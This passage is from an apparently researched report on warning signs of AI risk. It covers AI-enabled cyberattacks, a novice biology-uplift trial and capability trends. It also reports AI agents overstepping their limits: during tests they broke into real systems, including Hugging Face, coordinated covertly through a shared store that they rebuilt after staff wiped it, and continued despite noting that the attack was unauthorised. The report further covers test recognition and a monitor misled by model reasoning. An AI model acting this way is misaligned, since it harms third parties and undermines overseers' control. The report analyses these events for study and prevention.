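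| Zero-day exploit built with AI | Claude exploiting weaknesses in live systems, November 2025 | Partly | Six months | Apparently before large-scale use |
| Ransomware attack run by an agent | University research on autonomous ransomware, August 2025 | Yes | Ten months | After the agent had encrypted the records |

None of these signs showed when the misuse would occur, and Anthropic anticipated the trend but not its timing. It writes that it had expected such capabilities to keep developing, but that the speed at which they did so at scale stood out.

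The table also makes the signs look more reliable than they are, because it includes only attacks that happened. Boettiger and Hastings found the same bias in studies of past collapses. Suppose researchers demonstrate fifty possible AI attacks in one year and criminals carry out three of them the next. Those three demonstrations will look like good warnings in hindsight, but only 6% of the demonstrations were followed by an attack. Nobody has compiled a list of the demonstrations that led to nothing, so the share of these warnings that prove correct is unknown.

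It was easier to predict what would happen after the first case. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that the techniques in the espionage campaign would spread. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was using the same approach. One suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuild it until it went undetected. These cases do not show how common such attacks have become, because Anthropic selected them for being notable and was judging its own prediction. But they fit the pattern in conflict data, where a recent event is a good guide to further events of the same kind.

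### How "first" depends on the definition

News reports differed on what made JadePuffer new. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) described an attack with no human directing it. *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) more cautiously presented the "first" as a claim. Two days later, a Ukrainian report, *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026), relayed Sysdig's clarification that a person had set up the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim. Someone had also stolen the login details for the victim's database in an earlier break-in and given them to the agent.

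JadePuffer qualifies as a first case if AI has to do all of the technical work, but not if the attack must involve no humans at all. If AI only has to do most of the work in some kind of attack, the espionage campaign met that standard ten months earlier. The lead time also depends on the definition. The university's article came ten months before Sysdig's announcement, but less than three weeks before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, which was already under way by then.

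The first reported case may also not be the first to occur. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites with it. This may have happened before Google's announcement in May, but Anthropic did not report it until September. Anthropic can monitor only its own models, and an attacker who runs a model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer. Investigators then have to infer from the code and other traces whether AI was involved.

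### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's account of how they did it:

- In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
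- In September, they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of fake interviews, they sent him a coding test that contained malware.
- On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to start emptying the wallets.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the victim's AI was new. He said the attackers' other methods, such as the fake recruiter and the malicious file, were familiar and "none of it required a model". Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, instead said of the theft that AI is "making hacking so much easier now", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

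The published timeline supports Segal, since it contains no step in which the attackers used a model of their own. They could have used one to write the malware or the recruiter's messages without leaving a trace, so Zhao may still be right, but there is no public evidence that they did. Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to play down the attackers' use of AI.

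The theft counts as AI misuse if the term covers any deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, since the attackers used Binance's tool, but not if attackers must bring their own AI. How skilfully criminals use AI was the wrong warning sign to track. A closer sign appeared in September, when Anthropic described a criminal who tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over its credentials, then tried similar methods on about thirty other AI companies in four days. Anthropic warned its customers that the systems they build around AI give attackers a way in, but the warning came only weeks before 20 October and did not name a company or a date.

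Binance had more specific warnings of its own. That year it had stopped 57 threats that it suspected were linked to North Korea, which the FBI blames for the theft (North Korea denies it). The company therefore had good reason to expect more attempts, and in June it caught this one early. But it did not recognise that the attackers could use what they had learned from the first computer to reach other employees.

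### From knowledge to a biological weapon

For biological weapons, researchers mostly test what information AI models can provide, which is only part of what an attacker would need. The attacker would also have to obtain materials and equipment, do difficult laboratory work by hand, produce enough of the agent in a usable form, and release it effectively, all without being caught.

You can't learn much about a whole process by testing one stage. Suppose a process has five stages and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100.

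| Effect of AI | Chance of completing all five stages | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,125 | |
| One stage becomes certain | 1 in 625 | 5-fold |
| Every stage becomes twice as likely to succeed | About 1 in 98 | 32-fold |

A test of the stage that became certain would produce an alarming result, although the attacker would still almost always fail. If AI instead doubled the chance of success at every stage, each test would show a moderate improvement while the overall risk rose far more. Multiplying the chances is only a rough guide, because a person who is good at one stage is probably good at others, and people can try again or find partners. But it explains why a score on a biology exam, however high, cannot be converted directly into a risk of attack.

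### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these laboratory skills directly. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

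The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group did so, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The groups did not differ significantly on this measure or on any single task, although 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells compared with 55% of the internet group.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggested that AI makes success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.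 The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that the models helped people start and make progress even when they did not finish.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often supplied the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were useful, while the group without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

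Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. At 27%, about 21 novices in the AI group would have succeeded, but only four did. However, the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's margin of error.

The trial does not show what an attacker could do today. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Anthropic (2026) states that its models from the year of the trial tested clearly below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance about current models. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and did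 not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. These choices, and switching off the models' safety filters, made the work easier than it would be in reality. But people with more training or more skill in using AI might have benefited more.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

The trial measured capability, which is what a person can do with a model's help. Misusing AI also requires intent, the wish to cause harm, and opportunity, which means access to a model that will help, to the necessary materials, and to a target. Hong and colleagues gave their participants the opportunity and paid them to try.

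Most indicators of AI misuse likewise measure capability. Benchmarks and trials measure it before release, and companies use the results to decide when a model needs stronger biology safeguards. Tests of those safeguards cover part of opportunity. Intent is much harder to measure, and risk can't be estimated from a capability test without it. In the five-stage example, suppose ten people a year attempt an attack. If AI doubles their chance of passing each stage, the expected rate rises from one success in about 300 years to one in about ten. With a hundred attempts a year, it rises from one in about 30 years to about one a year. A perfect test of the model would measure the 32-fold increase in each attempt's chance of success, but not the number of attempts.

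Anthropic's monitoring shows how hard it is to recognise intent. Its 2026 report describes five cases of research that could support biological weapons development, including work on bird flu and toxins. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. The same research could lead to vaccines or medicines. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic also argues that users who reveal a wish to cause harm are often unsophisticated, since more capable ones hide it. If so, a warning sign based on stated intent would tend to catch the least dangerous people. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing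 basic or defensive research.

The opportunity for misuse can change without any change in the models. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters confined the researcher to its weakest models, which offered mainly clerical help. In another case, Anthropic banned a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days and began using more permissive models from other companies for requests that Claude would refuse. The help a determined user can get therefore depends partly on the least protected capable model, so one developer's safeguard tests cannot measure it.

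Model capability is a better indicator for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, partly because many criminals already want to break into computers and anything connected to the internet is a potential target. A lack of skill often held these criminals back, so attacks can follow quickly once models supply it. Few people intend to carry out a biological attack, and the materials are harder to get. Models could become much more capable for years without such an attack, or a single person could use them for one immediately.

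Even for cyberattacks, forecasters who look only at tests of the newest, most capable models can overestimate what attackers are able to use. Almost all of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving its more powerful Fable and Mythos models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic credits its safeguards for the lack of cyberattacks using Fable and Mythos.

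### Warnings without a date

A warning can be useful without predicting when an attack will happen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had no evidence that anyone was planning an attack. A later trial found no significant benefit to novices, but it could not rule out a doubling of their success rate, so it does not show that the safeguards were a mistake.

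Once a company knows that attacks like the fake coding test happen, some precautions are worth taking even if it can't predict when the next one will come. Segal advises engineers to run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. This costs almost nothing, and he argues that it would stop such an attack even if the engineer suspected nothing.

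Precautions that have continuing drawbacks are harder to justify in this way. Anthropic deliberately let the two toxin projects proceed largely unhindered, because a filter strict enough to stop them would also block research into new medicines. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A developer can learn from an undated warning which kind of harm to prepare for, but not how long the precautions will be needed.

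## First losses of control over AI systems

Misuse requires someone who wants to cause harm, but an AI system could escape human control without anyone intending it. No one is known to have permanently lost control of an AI system, but in 2026 models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests on simulated targets. These breaches are the best available evidence on how well warning signs work, because developers had already published test results for the same models or earlier ones.

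### From odd behaviour to irreversible loss

For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed how governments and researchers define loss of control. They sort events by severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm. A deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. With harmless behaviour in tests added at the bottom, these categories form a ladder:

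| Event | Category in the *Playbook* | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted behaviour inside a contained test | None, since it does no harm | Yes, many times |
| Unauthorised entry into a real outside system | Deviation | Yes, in 2026 |
| Great damage that people struggle to contain | Bounded loss of control | No known case |
| Harm that nobody can reverse | Strict loss of control | No |

Under some definitions, the breaches already count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal whose definition includes any AI system operating beyond the scope its operators intended. The Singapore Consensus uses a stricter definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The companies could still stop the models in 2026, so under that definition the breaches are precursors.

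### The breaches of 2026

The breaches happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated target and retrieve hidden data. The testers had left out some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

OpenAI had the most extensive breach. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents, most of them running an internal research model, got out of an isolated test environment. They were supposed to work separately, but they used a shared software store as a message board and divided up the work. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their exercises. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also gained administrator access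 to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some agents declined to take part, while others wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised and continued anyway.

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three breaches on 30 July, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. In all four, Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

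| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's data | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and copied user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Simulated |
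| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Simulated, then real, at which point it stopped |

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It attributes the breaches to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

Other testers had similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Meta said in August that its models had also broken into real systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

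The apparent rate of such behaviour depends on what counts as an opportunity. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found six offending runs, or about 1 in 23,500. In August it found a seventh among transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found no other case of similar severity, which makes the rate by that count about 1 in 69 million. In the British test, the rate was 21%. These figures cover different models, exercises and degrees of seriousness, but they show that an average over all uses is little help in identifying the conditions in which a model is dangerous.

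### What earlier tests had shown

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) assessed the company's models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend. They judged that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was low, but cautioned in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the company's evaluations could miss some misaligned reasoning.

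The earliest known breach came in January 2026, when the early version of Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine. Anthropic did not discover it until August. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) found no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, but the company did not yet know about the breach when it published the report. The finding may still have been correct, since the model seems to have been reckless rather than pursuing a hidden aim, but an indicator of hidden aims gives no warning of recklessness.

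Anthropic had seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning before the breaches. Its system cards, the documents that describe test results for each model, report that Claude Mythos Preview improperly searched for user credentials and that Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic concludes that the breaches were more severe cases of known failures. Its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them" because it had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real.

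METR came closer to predicting the kind of event. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought that small ones were plausible, but that the agents couldn't make them highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially "in the coming months". By July, OpenAI's agents were cooperating without their operators' knowledge and had re-established their message board after staff wiped it. The match isn't exact, because OpenAI had started these agents itself. METR's summary also gave no probability or date to score the forecast against.

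The most specific signs came from inside OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team notices use of the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
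| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the software store fails |
| 8 July | Staff finish rebuilding the store, and agents regain internet access the same day |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert leads to a full investigation |

These signs were a usable warning because they indicated both the kind of event and its approximate timing. OpenAI staff saw agents evading the controls meant to isolate them about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI failed to act on this warning and acknowledges that it should have responded earlier. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

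This conclusion also relies on hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff investigated and found to be false alarms, so outsiders cannot calculate how precise the alerts are. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they are likely to do better on this case than on a new one.

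### Signs in training and in the task

When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which can reinforce it. The increase could have served as an early warning during training if anyone had been measuring it.

The same approach would not have singled out Mythos 5. Anthropic looked for mild biased reasoning in its training records and found it in 3.4% of episodes early in that model's training, but only 2.0% late in training. Opus 5, which showed much less severe bias in later tests, stayed between 2.5% and 2.7%. A more specific measure did better. It counted reckless or dishonest acts in certain computer tasks that a model excused as simulated. Such acts also declined during Mythos 5's training, but early on they were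 far more common than at any checkpoint of the other models examined. Anthropic chose this measure after the breach, when it knew what excuse to look for.

The exercises themselves may be a better guide. Before the breach, 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluation had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These were 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of those discussed on the message board during the breach. Anthropic's models also tended to look outside the exercise after failing to solve it from within. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. Testers can check for the risky combination of an unsolvable task and a route to the internet without knowing anything about a model's motives.

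### Three proposed sets of indicators

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* combines many test results into a single score. It adapts theories of crime that explain harmful conduct by motivation, capability and weak control. For AI, it measures 13 aspects using 29 tasks:

| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy |
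| Harmful capability | Autonomy, cyberattack skills, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
| Evasion of monitoring | Awareness of its situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

The overall score is the product of the three factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If each factor is 0.5, the score is 0.125, and if any factor is zero, the score is zero. The reasoning is that a system with harmful motives but no ability to act on them poses little danger, as does a capable system that its monitors always catch.

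The researchers compared the scores of 13 models with their behaviour in 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and another AI model monitoring it missed this. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84. For individual combinations of model and scenario, it was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation.

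This is more validation than most proposals receive, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could be from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are not fully independent. The score and the definition of failure both include evading a monitor, which would raise the correlation. Both also rely on artificial tests, so a model that behaves differently in real use could distort both in the same way. The score has not been tested against real breaches. Anthropic's models went undetected without trying to hide, because nobody was looking, and a score based on evasion would not capture that.

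The *Playbook* avoids measuring motives and capabilities because Stix and colleagues consider both poorly understood. They recommend examining where a system is deployed, what it can affect and what it is permitted to do. This would have drawn attention to internet access, which all the breaches had in common. A review of documents alone would still have failed at Anthropic, where everyone believed that access was off. The *Playbook* gives no probabilities for its scenarios and does not test whether its recommendations reduce incidents, so it offers precautions rather than an indicator that can rise before an event.

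In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) draw on published research and interviews with 14 experts to list 12 traces that outsiders could detect without a developer's help. They prioritise conversations in which users report deceptive AI behaviour, unexpected connections or copies of a system across cloud services, and mismatches between a system's reports to its operators and its actions. The experts trust outputs most, for example when an agent does far more than a task requires or uses sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. They trust round-the-clock activity less because it is easy to imitate.

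Bollinger and colleagues state that they have not validated the framework against real incidents because no loss of control has been confirmed. The breaches give mixed evidence on outside detection. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion three days before the OpenAI alert that led to the full investigation, but it could presumably see its own systems, which an outside monitor could not. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Most of the traces would appear only once a system was misbehaving, so the lead time would depend on how long the harm took to grow, as with earthquake early warning.

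### When a system recognises a test

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe behaviour that undermines human control as both an early warning of loss of control and a major obstacle to testing. Testing is difficult partly because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

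Suppose a model takes a dangerous action in 10% of real tasks, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.4%, which is one twenty-fifth of the real rate. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the model may have known it was being tested. The British finding does not establish that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it suspects a test, since a model can consider that it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway.

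In Anthropic's breaches, two of the models made the opposite mistake and took the real internet for a simulation. When Anthropic later recreated such situations artificially, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as less dangerous, and this test can't show how often these models would cause harm when they wrongly believe that a real system is fake.

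The results also do not closely match the record of real breaches. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, took severely harmful actions in 22% of the simulated runs. Opus 4.8, which has no known breach, did so in 39%. Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 27%, but it had the highest rate, 70%, in another simulation that measured attempts to leave the test environment. Real breaches depended partly on which models happened to be connected to the internet, so a perfect match was unlikely. Still, a developer choosing the safest model would reach different conclusions depending on which simulation they used.

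Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 breach, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

Good behaviour in a real incident can be a matter of luck. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped once it identified its target as real. When researchers later reran that model many times from the same point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs.

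### What METR could and could not confirm

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the period up to 15 July, before the company found its breaches. It raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from very low to low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. Anthropic listed several ways it could be wrong, including that dangerous capabilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

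Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

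METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's indicators work. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, that reassurance will no longer hold as they improve, though the same tests might still give good results. METR's review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

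### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers may be able to forecast some kinds of failure before they have seen one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) consider a model that gives only safe answers in a small trial but will receive billions of requests after release. The absence of failures in the trial sets only an upper limit on the risk, so they instead measure how close each query comes to causing a failure.

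They call the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. This chance may be far too small to notice in ordinary testing. For a specific harmful answer, researchers can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. They then convert *p* to a score,

*s* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of very rare floods from shorter records, shows that the upper tails of many different distributions have similar shapes. Jones and colleagues use this to assume that, among the riskiest queries, the share scoring above *s* follows

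ln(share above *s*) = *a* − *bs*,

where *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the highest-scoring test queries. In a sample of *n* queries, the highest score will be roughly the one that a share of 1/*n* exceeds. Solving for the largest elicitation probability gives

−ln *p*(max) = *C* *n*^(−1/*b*),

where *C* is another constant. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks −ln *p*(max) by the same factor. In an invented example in which that factor is one half, the riskiest query changes as follows:

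| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest query causes a failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who sent 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures and might conclude that the model was safe. But the developer could compare the riskiest queries in samples of 100 and 1,000 to forecast that a much larger set would contain a query that causes a failure one time in ten.

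Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of unwanted behaviours with up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. The behaviours included helping users to make dangerous chemicals and acting to gain power. The method thus gives some warning before a behaviour first occurs in a particular model, and nobody has yet shown that the frameworks based on lists of traits can do this. It forecasts how much use is likely to produce a failure, and a developer who knows how fast use is growing can convert that into an approximate date.

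The forecast holds only if the riskiest queries after release follow the same pattern as those in the test. A new model, a new tool or users who search for weaknesses could change that pattern. Developers also have to specify in advance the behaviour they are testing for, and the model must not act differently because it recognises the test.

The breaches of 2026 would have strained these assumptions. They arose during long runs, some with thousands of actions, in which the chance of a harmful act depended on everything the model had already tried, making it much harder to measure than the probability of a single answer. Anthropic had also never tested an unsolvable exercise combined with mixed signs about whether the environment was real. Extrapolating from exercises that had solutions would have meant fitting the line to the tail of a different distribution.

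## Crossing capability thresholds

The crossing of a capability threshold should be easier for developers to anticipate than a first misuse or a first loss of control, because they can test a model's abilities as often as they like and the timing doesn't depend on an attacker's decision. The ability may have risen along a measurable trend for years before the crossing, much as debt rises before a banking crisis. The crossing looks sudden because a threshold divides a continuous scale in two.

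Suppose a test score doubles every six months and the threshold is eight times today's score. If *D* is the doubling time, then

time left = *D* × log₂(threshold / current score).

Eight is three doublings, so the developer has 18 months to prepare. If the doubling time falls to three months, only nine remain.

| Months from now | Score, doubling every six months | Score, doubling every three months |
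|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 8 (threshold) |
| 18 | 8 (threshold) | 64 |

The usable warning is shorter still, because the developer has to notice that the trend has changed. If a measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, the developer can't be sure of the change until the score is twice what the old trend predicted. That takes six months, leaving three before the score reaches the threshold. An error in today's score also changes the forecast. If the true score is 2 rather than 1, even the slower trend reaches the threshold in 12 months instead of 18.

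### Abrupt scores and gradual abilities

A few years ago, researchers disagreed about whether such trends existed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models of many sizes scored close to zero, while the largest did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted the jump.

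Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model must get all ten steps of a problem right and has a chance *p* of getting each one right, its chance of solving the problem is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of solving the whole problem |
|---|---|
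| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The first column rises steadily, but someone who sees only the second would see almost no improvement until the model was already good at the individual steps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When they rescored models' answers with partial credit, the improvement looked gradual.

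Jumps in capability can be dangerous even if, as critics of emergence argue, they result from all-or-nothing scoring. An attack program that gets nine steps out of ten right still fails, so for many dangerous abilities the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. The critics' explanation suggests that testing the steps separately could give a warning. But the developer has to choose the right steps in advance, whereas the critics already knew which abilities had jumped.

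### METR's time horizons

The trend that people most often extrapolate comes from METR, the evaluation organisation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

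chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a task takes a person and β determines how quickly success declines on longer tasks. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance. If β is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the model has an 80% chance on a two-hour task.

A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, and it cannot do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

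METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* gives a later estimate of the doubling time, about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. The horizon grows about threefold a year at the first rate and about tenfold at the second.

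This change lets us check the invented example against real data. The original paper put the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at around 110 minutes. Reaching 16 hours would take a little over three doublings, or 22 months at the old rate, which means early 2027. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The timing suggests that the model had reached about that level only 13 months after o3, close to the 11 months that the faster trend would have predicted. The comparison is rough because METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, but a planner who relied on the seven-month doubling would have had about nine months less to prepare than expected.

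The notice also shows that a measure can stop being useful before the ability it tracks reaches the threshold. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) had already stated that most of its tasks took people eight hours or less and that leading models could complete many of them. METR spent the following year building longer tasks. Its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), reports that measurement is getting harder.

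The update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A forecaster who extrapolates from programming tasks could therefore predict far too early a date for crossing a threshold that depends on choosing good research questions.

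*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, but a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a 3.5-month doubling time, that would move the date a threshold is crossed about four months earlier or later.

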